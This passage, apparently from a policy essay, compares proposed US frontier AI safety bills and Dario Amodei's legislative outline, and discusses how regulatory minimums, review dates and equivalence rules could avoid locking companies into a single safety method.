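| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

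The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

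Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At Christiano's rate of a one-in-three chance per year, superintelligence would have about a 46% chance of arriving before then. They also criticize the FRONTIER Act for lacking binding standards, and say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

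In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to meeting these demands, while the revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first. The draft then under negotiation in the Senate took a different approach. As Stan describes it, the draft would have legally required developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, but it would also have overridden state laws. Companies could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

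It is still unclear how much variety the bills would allow. If the Commerce Department's standards under the SAFE AI Act required a list of techniques, companies would become more alike. If the standards required results or safety cases instead, companies could keep their different methods. The FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most freedom, which would help the four careful companies experiment but make the fifth harder to control.

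### Amodei's plan

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published his own outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

The technology analyst Parekh (2026) gives the details in a newsletter in *AI*. Developers would have to assess each frontier model from the start of training or internal use, even if they never released it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. To control the pace of development, a qualified agency would block any model that reached a dangerous level of capability without matching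 safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Federal law would mostly set a minimum, and a company that obeyed it could still face lawsuits.

Amodei has long argued that companies can also raise each other's standards voluntarily, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. This is his account of his own company, and the pressure works only on companies that want the same recruits. In the five-company example, if competition for talent halved the risk at the four careful companies but did not change it at the fifth, the chance of a catastrophe would fall only from 23.2% to 21.6%.

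Anthropic's own conduct shows the limits of acting alone. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, as Parekh notes. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waited 60 to 90 days while its rivals didn't would lose ground to them, so the gap between the voluntary wait and the proposed one is a good argument for making the rule binding.

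Critics have questioned whether Anthropic should be shaping the rules at all. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written about an earlier essay by Amodei, asked whether the AI industry should be policing itself and observed that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the November plan has had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

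The plan answers part of Karpf's objection, since a government agency would have the final say. It is also far stronger than the October draft as Hashim describes it. But an essay commits Anthropic to very little. A legislator should wait to see whether the company's lobbyists support the same powers when they appear in a bill.

On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh points out that they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. A careless fifth company could decline to take part.

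### Keeping a minimum from becoming a monoculture

A minimum can push every company toward the same method even if it forbids no others. If a regulator publishes one method as an example of what it would accept, lawyers recommend that method because nobody gets into trouble for using it. Auditors and engineers then learn to work with it, and that familiarity keeps it in the lead, as it did for the light water reactor.

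The July text of the FRONTIER Act pushes slightly in this direction, because developers would have to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" best practices. That makes sense for areas like cybersecurity, where other industries have long experience, but much less for alignment techniques, which may be widely accepted only because they make today's products behave well.

Review dates can help. Under the July text, officials must review the requirements for frameworks at least once a year and update them as necessary. But an overworked agency may find it easiest to leave the old rules alone. A stronger version would make each required method lapse after, say, two years unless the regulator published fresh evidence for it. The duty to reach a safe result would never lapse, so a company that dropped the old method would have to present a safety case for its replacement. If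 the whole minimum expired instead, a careless company could do as it liked.

Between reviews, an equivalence rule lets a company replace a required method with another that it can show to be at least as safe. Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. By contrast, the competitor clauses let a company compare itself with a weaker rival.

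How much proof the regulator demands will decide whether anybody uses the rule. Suppose the required filter lets through 1% of attacks. If a company tried about 300 independent attacks on a different filter and none succeeded, it could be 95% confident that this filter's rate was below 1%. For a rate of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 attacks with no successes, and for the rarest catastrophes no feasible number of tests would be enough. In those cases the company could run its new safeguard alongside the required one, and ask to drop the old one only after the new one had caught everything the old one caught.
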